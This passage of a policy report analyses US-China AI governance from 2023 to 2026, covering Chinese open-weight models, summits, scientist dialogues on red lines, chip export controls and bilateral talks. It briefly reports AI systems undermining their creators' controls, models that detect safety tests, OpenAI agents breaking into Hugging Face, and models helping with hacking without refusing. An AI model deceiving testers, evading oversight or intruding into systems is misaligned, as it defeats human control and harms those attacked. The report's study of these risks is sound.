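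China's chip drive is perhaps the more telling evidence. US export controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power, which has probably held them back more than any Chinese safety rule. A government that wanted slower frontier AI could leave that shortage in place. China has instead invested heavily in making its own chips, including through a third national semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The slower pace of Chinese AI is therefore not a sign of restraint. The investment doesn't prove that China would refuse a deal, since countries have good reasons to make chips that have nothing to do with superintelligence, and few governments would accept a limit that only a rival controls.

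Chinese developers have still stayed fairly close behind American ones. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### The argument over open weights

The leading Chinese models of 2026 were mostly free to download. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), an essay for a Beijing reading society, presents three of them as a collective breakthrough: Kimi K3, the full version of DeepSeek V4 Pro from August, and GLM-5.3. Anyone can run them without paying for a licence, and the developers' own services charge a fraction of the American price. Zhou contrasts this with American companies that keep their weights private and charge for access, though he notes that Meta also released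 an open-weight version of its strongest model in August.

Xi has personally supported this approach. The day after Kimi K3 came out, he told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The 2021 five-year plan had already encouraged institutions to publish their code. Companies also have commercial motives. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* explains that a free model can make an obscure laboratory famous. It also reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured openness, while the company's marketing team wanted the higher income of a closed model.

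Open weights bring the Chinese state influence abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that they also help spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries and widen the market for Chinese chips. One study found that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads in a year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones.

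China's case for open models also includes a safety argument, which is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Outsiders can inspect an open model, and defenders can adapt it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the widely used Linux operating system. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models were less useful.

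But attackers can use the same tool. Axios also reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The developer of a closed model who notices such misuse can cut off the customer, fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that after an open release "these options are lost permanently".

The permanence of a release matters more for mutual restraint than any single attack. If the United States and China agreed next year to limit models with dangerous skills, the agreement could cover new training and future releases, but neither government could recall a model that thousands of people had already copied. Each release of a stronger model therefore reduces what a later agreement could achieve.

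Open releases are weaker evidence about Beijing's intentions than they first appear, because a government can allow the release of a model it thinks is safe enough and still be willing to limit a more dangerous one. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That judgement was defensible on the evidence available in July. In 41 attempts in the Chrome tests, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choice, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

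Kimi K3.1 Pro makes that defence harder. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It also found that Kimi did not refuse in the hacking tests. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had named Claude Mythos as a danger to China. Two months later, a Chinese company made a model of similar ability available to everyone, including China's enemies. Either officials did not foresee this, or they accepted it as a consequence of the open-weight policy. Both explanations weaken the case that Beijing already limits dangerous capabilities.

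### Delayed and withheld models

Companies usually allow little time before release, as Kimi K3 shows. The British and American assessment appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The weights still came out within days, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026).

The exception is GLM-5.3. Z.ai made the model available in August but held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. By 23 September Zhou was describing the weights as fully public, so the delay lasted about six weeks at most. Zhou, a patriotic commentator, also boasted that GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Mythos 5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, the same skill that had made Z.ai hesitate.

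A short delay can still do some good, because it gives defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Waiting also put Z.ai at some disadvantage, since its rivals were publishing immediately. But the delay concerned hacking, not loss of control, and Z.ai did not cancel the release or stop training stronger models. There is also no sign that the government ordered the delay, so it is better evidence that a Chinese company will take a specific danger seriously than that the Chinese state will.

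Moonshot may have moved a little in the same direction. In October it restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, although UK AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the restrictions did not extend to the model itself.

The record shows that China is not already holding back its AI developers, contrary to what some hopeful accounts of its regulation imply. If the United States slowed down tomorrow, Chinese companies could catch up without breaking any Chinese rule. But this does not reveal how China would answer an American offer of mutual restraint. A government that would stop if its rival stopped has no obvious reason to stop first, particularly when it is months behind.

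The state already has much of the regulatory system it would need to change that. The CAC decides which AI services may launch, and it could add a hacking test to registration more easily than most governments could build such a system from scratch. Open weights would need a separate rule that applied before publication. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), which would treat open models differently according to their risk. By late October China also had new export controls on AI, though AI Safety in China did not expect them to end open-weight releases. If a tiered system kept the weights of a leading Chinese model private because of a dangerous capability, it would be the first clear case of the state holding back a developer for that reason.

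## What came of Chinese participation in safety summits and unofficial dialogues?

China sent delegates to all four global AI summits between 2023 and 2026 and endorsed the declarations of three, but none of those declarations limited what anyone could build. Chinese scientists signed much stronger statements at unofficial dialogues with foreign colleagues, calling for red lines on AI that copies itself, deceives its developers or helps design weapons. Some of the scientists' wording reappeared in 2025 in a text from a government-backed Chinese association, but no Chinese law or binding standard includes it.

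### The four summits

Britain invited China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite fierce opposition. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), a vice-minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries also signed. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety.

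Britain and the United States also used the summit to announce the first national AI safety institutes, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. China took part in the report but not the institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that three senior Chinese scientists helped oversee the January 2025 edition. They included Zeng Yi, who later argued in the People's Daily for slowing down, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

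The International AI Safety Report describes evidence and recommends no policies, so China gave up very little by contributing to it. Its participation may still help, because two governments that accept the same evidence have one less thing to argue about. More than 30 countries backed the 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), which covers models that learn to tell a safety test from real use. TC260's framework described the same behaviour seven months later, though its drafters credited industry reports.

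China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not join the countries that promised to link their safety institutes. It was not among the network's ten members when the network first met, in San Francisco that November, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. The reason is unsettled, but DigiChina lists explanations that observers suggested in private. China may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

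Chinese companies did more at Seoul than their government did. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would act. 01.AI and MiniMax signed in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 companies signed a domestic version of these commitments, written by a Chinese industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. The alliance revised it in July 2025 and gained five more signatories, including the phone maker Vivo and the telecoms company ZTE. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the revision added promises to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and join international dialogues, but did not define those risks. None of the seven commitments that Concordia AI describes includes a threshold for action, which was the most useful part of the Seoul commitments.

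For the Paris summit in February 2025, Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his special envoy, who was much more senior than the vice-minister sent to Bletchley. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* nevertheless describes the government delegation as low-key. China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. This made China look like the more cooperative power, especially as US Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. But the statement had little to do with catastrophic risk, and signing it required no restraint.

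At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, China was again represented by a vice-minister of science, Chen Jiachang. I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, reports that Chen presented Xi's 2023 governance initiative and China's achievements in AI. The delegation was smaller than in Paris and mostly repeated earlier positions, according to the think tank IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, called China "all but absent". The summit took place during the week of Chinese New Year, and India is a strategic rival of China, so the low turnout is poor evidence that China had lost interest in safety.

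China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with 84 other countries. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The day before, the White House official Michael Kratsios had told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States could sign despite holding that view only because the declaration required so little of it.

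The summits had drifted away from safety, their original subject, and China was putting more effort into its own conference. Five months after the New Delhi summit, that conference, held in Shanghai, launched WAICO and attracted official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Switzerland will host the next summit in the original series in 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that such meetings have little leverage because nearly all frontier development happens in the United States and China, so other countries cannot force them to address safety.

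### A counterpart to foreign safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted alongside the Paris summit, gave foreign safety institutes a Chinese organisation to talk to. Its eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two research bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. Unlike the others, CCID mainly serves industry and has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent development interests.

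Several groups had wanted to become China's national institute. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, and over the following months rival institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. A network let the government avoid choosing between them. It was unclear whether the government had approved the association until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, an NDRC official, confirmed that its founders had acted "with the support of the government".

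The Chinese association's job is to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. The British institute started with £50 million a year, now has more than 100 staff, and tests models for skills such as hacking. Some of the Chinese association's members also test models, including for whether they help with dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues find the quality of that work sometimes unclear. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

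Singer and colleagues think Beijing supports this arrangement mostly because it gives China a seat in international discussions without new duties for its developers. They also believe that the experts involved are sincerely worried. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), by the same three researchers, argued that the association still faced obstacles in turning its ambition into influence. One is that Washington has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts US exports to the organisations it names. American institutes would therefore have to be careful about working with the academy.

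### Five dialogues among scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced much more specific proposals than the summits. Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the dialogues. Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

At the first meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, the participants wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. In their statement, printed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted operators to be required to shut down every copy of a system immediately if it crossed a red line, and leading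 developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

They named the red lines at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
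- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The other four lines depend on the ban on deception, because a model that can fool its testers could pass any test of whether it crosses them. To enforce the lines, the participants proposed letting developers sell abroad only if their country met global standards, as checked by an international audit. That would give governments a commercial reason to comply. But no government has adopted the list, so there is no agreed consequence when a system comes close to one of the lines, as OpenAI's agents arguably did when they broke into Hugging Face.

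The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the non-profit FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. FAR.AI's founder was a participant, so the account is not independent, and officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything.

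In Venice that September, the participants worked on how states might carry out such rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels suggesting that a model is approaching a red line. A developer whose model exceeded these thresholds would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the model's design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training, which would amount to a conditional pause for a single model. The participants also called for research into how states could check each other's claims, and for governments to keep safety research separate from their wider rivalry.

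By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, participants were warning about existing AI systems as well as future ones. They wrote that some had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They asked developers to test advanced models rigorously, let testers attack them, and monitor them before and after release. They asked states to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. They also wanted investment in systems that are safe by design, so that developers would rely less on safeguards added later.

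The Shanghai signatories were closer to Chinese policymaking than the founders at Ditchley had been. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists among them Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council; and Wei Kai of CAICT, who also chairs a working group of the alliance behind the companies' safety pledge. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official account does not specify which risks they discussed.

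The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to criminals and terrorists who use AI. The participants predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to the text reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also said governments and developers should agree on thresholds for hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and should put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

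This narrower subject may be easier for Beijing to accept, since Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also fears AI-assisted hacking, and neither government wants terrorists to have such tools. But the participants stressed that delays are particularly important for open weights, and China had no rule requiring such delays seven months later, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

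### From a statement to a state document

In Beijing, the scientists had invoked the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The closest precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both blocs as private individuals. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could detect underground nuclear tests without a permanent foreign staff. Within months, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept a few of them. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations, and the test ban treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests.

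The Pugwash scientists could give their governments a technical solution and some assurance that experts on the other side took it seriously, but they could not make either government accept inspectors. They also had the advantage that both governments were already negotiating a test ban, whereas the AI dialogues began before Washington and Beijing had held any official talks devoted to AI.

No Chinese law, standard or Party document appears to credit any of the AI dialogues. The best evidence that the dialogues had influence is the text that the China AI Safety and Development Association presented at its launch in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint. Several of its phrases closely match the statements from Beijing and Venice.

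| Subject | Scientists' statements, 2024 | Association's launch text, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what exists | "visibility into the most advanced AI in their borders" (Beijing) | keeping "abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems" |
| Power to intervene | "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | ability "to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
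| Agreeing on limits | "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| Early warning | "early-warning thresholds" for a model's capabilities (Venice) | "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |

The second match is even closer in Chinese, where the association's text uses *fenfa* (分发), "distribution", instead of "proliferation". Coincidence is unlikely, because Xue and Yao, who each headed one of the two institutes that hosted the launch, signed both statements. But the Chinese version is weaker than the English on early warning, because it refers only to giving warning (预警) about such systems and does not mention thresholds.

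The association is not a government body, and evidence that the summits and dialogues influenced Chinese policy is weaker after Paris. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released five months later, contains no red lines or thresholds. Its proposal for mutual recognition of safety assessments also appears in the Venice statement, but trade officials have used mutual recognition for decades, so the idea may not have come from the dialogues.

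Other resemblances are harder to interpret. TC260's first framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting, warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power. Those fears were already common among AI safety researchers, and Sheehan and Singer do not credit the dialogues in their analysis of the framework's second version. The idea that humans must control AI appeared in Chinese policy before the meeting. A government advisory committee that Xue chaired included it in a set of ethical norms in 2021, and Li called human control a red line in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting, according to AI Safety in China. As the committee's chair, Xue could advise the state without any dialogue. The meetings may have mattered more because they gave such advisers foreign allies and more precise proposals.

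Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, has the most direct known access to the leadership on AI of any scientist. He briefed the Politburo at its study session in April 2025, but he did not sign any of the first four statements. Three months after the briefing, he told the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on the subject. If he told the Politburo the same thing, the leadership heard the argument from a Chinese engineer it had chosen itself.

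### What the participants cannot promise

Sceptics of these dialogues point out that the participants share a scientific outlook but cannot commit their governments to anything. The Chinese signatories do have access to the government, as Xi has praised Yao's work in a public letter and Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry. But none of the leading figures runs a regulator, and the organisers invite people who already take the danger seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of the views of the officials who would have to approve a limit. Singer and colleagues describe the association's position as a minority view within Chinese AI policy. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 speech found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way experts do.

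Even the participants disagree on issues where Chinese interests are most at stake. In an article about the association's launch, Fu defended open-source models on safety grounds and challenged Bengio's warnings about them, though she granted that such models might be easier to misuse. Five months later, she and Bengio signed the Shanghai statement.

AI companies were also poorly represented. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba signed any of the first four statements, and the American signatories included a researcher from Anthropic but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. ByteDance had one signatory, Li Hang, in Beijing. Z.ai was more involved: its chief executive signed in Beijing, its chief scientist signed in Venice, and it was the first company in China to join the Seoul commitments. It also delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. The dialogues may have encouraged that caution,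 or Z.ai may have taken part because it was already cautious.

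## What did the US turn toward dominance consist of, and how did Beijing read it?

From January 2025 the US government made dominance in AI its official goal, scrapped the reporting requirements that President Joe Biden had placed on frontier developers, and treated China mainly as a rival to beat. It has not publicly offered to slow down if China did. Chinese officials called the American chip controls an attempt to suppress their industry, though they kept asking for talks. Washington loosened and tightened the controls several times, for reasons that had little to do with how safely China was developing AI.

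### The order, the speech and the plan

Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies training the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of federal law. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write a plan for this, and required them to suspend, revise or rescind any measures taken under Biden's order that stood in the way.

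The new order made a deal with China harder, though it doesn't mention China. A government that promises to limit dangerous AI has to know what its own companies are training, and Washington had just given up one legal means of finding out. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, noted in April that the new administration had also not indicated whether it would continue the talks that Biden's officials had begun in Geneva.

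At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The American Bazaar reports that he also accused "some authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, and promised to block such efforts. He named no country in that sentence, but Xi had sent a vice premier to the summit, and listeners could easily have guessed that Vance meant China.

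The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out in July, three days before China's plan. It has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", which it compares to the space race that the United States won. The section "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Other sections call for new controls on the parts of chip-making machines, technology that would reveal a chip's location, and tariffs on allies that sell China technology the United States refuses to sell it.

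The plan does address AI's dangers. It recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, and it calls for CAISI to test frontier models for skills in hacking and in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI is also supposed to publish evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions, which is why its tests of Kimi K2 Thinking included a score for that. The plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, partly for their "geostrategic value". Both governments were therefore promoting open weights, which would make it harder to limit dangerous models later.

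The US plan gives China no role in reducing these risks. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes a strategy that treats even America's partners mostly as customers or as obstacles to bring into line. The American law and policy site Just Security points out that China's plan named no country. This was polite and also diplomatically useful, because the contrast with the US plan implied much of the criticism of Washington.

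### Chip controls that changed direction

Biden's administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so Beijing's grievance is older than Trump's talk of dominance. Trump has moved the controls both ways:

- In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Sales stopped.
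- In July 2025 it agreed to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.
- In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 per cent share.
- On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in other countries.

The looser rules could have been a friendly signal, and China's leaders had a plausible reason to want them, because Chinese developers were short of computing power. But Washington asked for money in return, and did not ask Chinese companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities or delay publishing the weights. Beijing therefore had no reason to think that being more or less careful with AI would change its access to chips. It was also wary of the chips, and the Cyberspace Administration of China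 summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, just as sales were about to resume.

The November rule closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent time on the best American chips, which they could not buy, in data centres in Malaysia, for example. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, among other countries, must now identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the rule treats those countries as unusually likely to let chips reach unauthorised destinations.

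The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. A scandal had much to do with its timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the affair had emboldened members of Congress who wanted stricter controls.

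Beijing saw a new restriction on rented chips three days before Xi was due to meet Trump. According to the Bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed to China a channel for reporting AI incidents, so the same department was offering Beijing a hotline while cutting off its access to the chips. The two moves were compatible, and rivals often make both, but a Chinese official would have had to decide which was better evidence of American intentions.

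### The quarrel over copied models

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. The technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Kratsios's memo, as quoted by Asia Times, describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts that hid who was asking and jailbreaks that got the models to reveal information their makers wanted to protect. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of copying Claude in this way.

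*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the US claims groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry. Kyle Chan of Brookings told O'Brien that finding illicit distillation among so many legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but says the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese lab depends on illicit distillation.

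How much Chinese developers depend on copying matters a lot for mutual restraint. If they make much of their progress that way, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy, and China would slow somewhat whether or not its government agreed to. If they could do nearly as well on their own, an American pause would let them catch up. To the extent that they do depend on copying, distillation is a reason to worry less about stopping first, even though some people cite it as proof that China is a ruthless competitor.

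The memo committed the administration to share information with American companies, help them build defences and "explore" ways to hold the copiers accountable. A bill in the House of Representatives would go further by allowing, but not requiring, sanctions. Just Security favours that discretion because the president could hold back if Chinese laboratories stopped copying and gave commitments that outsiders could verify. This is one of the few conditional bargains in the American debate, but it would require China only to give up copying and would not limit how dangerous its models could be.

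### No guardrails, and talks anyway

Trump's language hardened in September 2026, after Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump called the company leaders' warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

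His government's actions were somewhat more mixed. In June he had signed an order letting companies decide whether the government should review their new models. That same month, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. It had to use export control law because it had no AI safety law. The ban was short and concerned only hacking, but it still stopped frontier models because of what they could do, and China has no known equivalent.

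On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). A few hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". By then Bessent had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed the incident channel (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump's public refusals were therefore a poor guide to what his officials would discuss. He was probably right about China's position in one respect, because Beijing had also rejected the companies' slowdown.

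The restrictions continued through the autumn. In October Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It also sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The chip rule followed, and on 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but gave no sign of wanting China's help with them.

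### Three Chinese readings

Chinese officials have mostly read all this as containment. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. Chinese officials had little need to infer this motive, since the Action Plan itself describes denying adversaries computing power as a matter of "geostrategic competition" as well as national security.

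The complaints nearly always came with a request to keep talking. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that after the October measures, the Commerce Ministry asked the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". In November the ministry threatened countermeasures, but only if Washington persisted, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes it as hoping to resolve the dispute through "consultation and cooperation". Xi's meeting with Trump went ahead two days later. Such public protests are routine, so they are better evidence of the position Beijing wants to hold than of what its leaders privately believe.

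A second reading is that American talk of safety is a tactic for keeping China behind. Beijing said something close to this when it dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council that month that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The Kratsios memo gave the suspicion some support by including a safety argument in what was otherwise a complaint about lost business. The argument was that copying lets foreign developers "strip security protocols" from models (quoted by ASIS International).

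The suspicion that safety is a pretext doesn't fit the Trump administration very well, though, because a government using that pretext would hardly ridicule safety in public. The suspicion is really about the American companies, and some of Trump's own circle share it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by a leading company to get rules written that hold back its rivals, and DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu would have agreed.

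In the third reading, American hostility to global rules gives China an opening to lead. Western analysts say this more plainly than Chinese officials do. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* describes the American attitude to international bodies as central to the two countries' diplomatic contest, and Roytburg thinks that Trump's stance lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. China acted as if this were so, proposing WAICO within days of the Action Plan. But leading in this way benefits China only while the United States stays away, which gives Beijing a reason to welcome American recklessness rather than negotiate to end it.

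### Whether an American lead makes restraint easier

Trump has argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did not explain how, but there is a serious case for it. Part of it comes from the Action Plan, which describes the risks in American models as "likely to be a preview" of what rivals will soon have, so the leading country has time to prepare its defences. A country that is well ahead can also pause to fix a problem more safely than one that is level or behind.

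The lead might also bring China into negotiations. Loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September 2026, so Washington had something Beijing wanted. Supporters of this view can note that China agreed to an official dialogue in May 2026, three weeks after the Kratsios memo and with the controls on the best chips still in place.

A cautious negotiator might advise either side not to give that sequence much weight, because each was pressuring the other.

 

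China showed in the 2025 trade war that it could cut off exports of rare earths, metals that many American industries depend on. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* lists this among Trump's reasons for keeping the truce. The two governments had met in Geneva in 2024, before anyone in the White House spoke of dominance.

The main objection to the American case is that it encourages Beijing to race. If Washington says that whoever wins AI wins everything, and restricts chips without saying what China could do to regain access, then the sensible response is to build chips and models at home as fast as possible. China has been doing that, but it was investing heavily in its own chips well before 2025, so American policy can at most have strengthened a decision Beijing had already made. The policy did not end Chinese concern about safety either, since China's strongest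 official warnings about loss of control came in the autumn of 2026, when relations over AI were at their worst.

An American lead protects people only if the US uses the extra time for caution, and Trump's position was that America must not slow down. This is a bigger weakness in the case for a lead than its effect on Beijing. The two-week ban in June is the only clear case of his government using any of its lead for caution. The lead was also only a few months, at least in hacking. That is enough time to patch some software, but it's much less likely to be enough to work out how to control a system that deceives its testers. A Chinese government that could see the gap closing also had less reason each month to offer anything in return for American restraint.

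## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed about AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military action. None of their agreements would limit AI development. Most of the agreements consist of a sentence or two that each government published separately. Neither government appears to have announced that the round of talks due in November took place.

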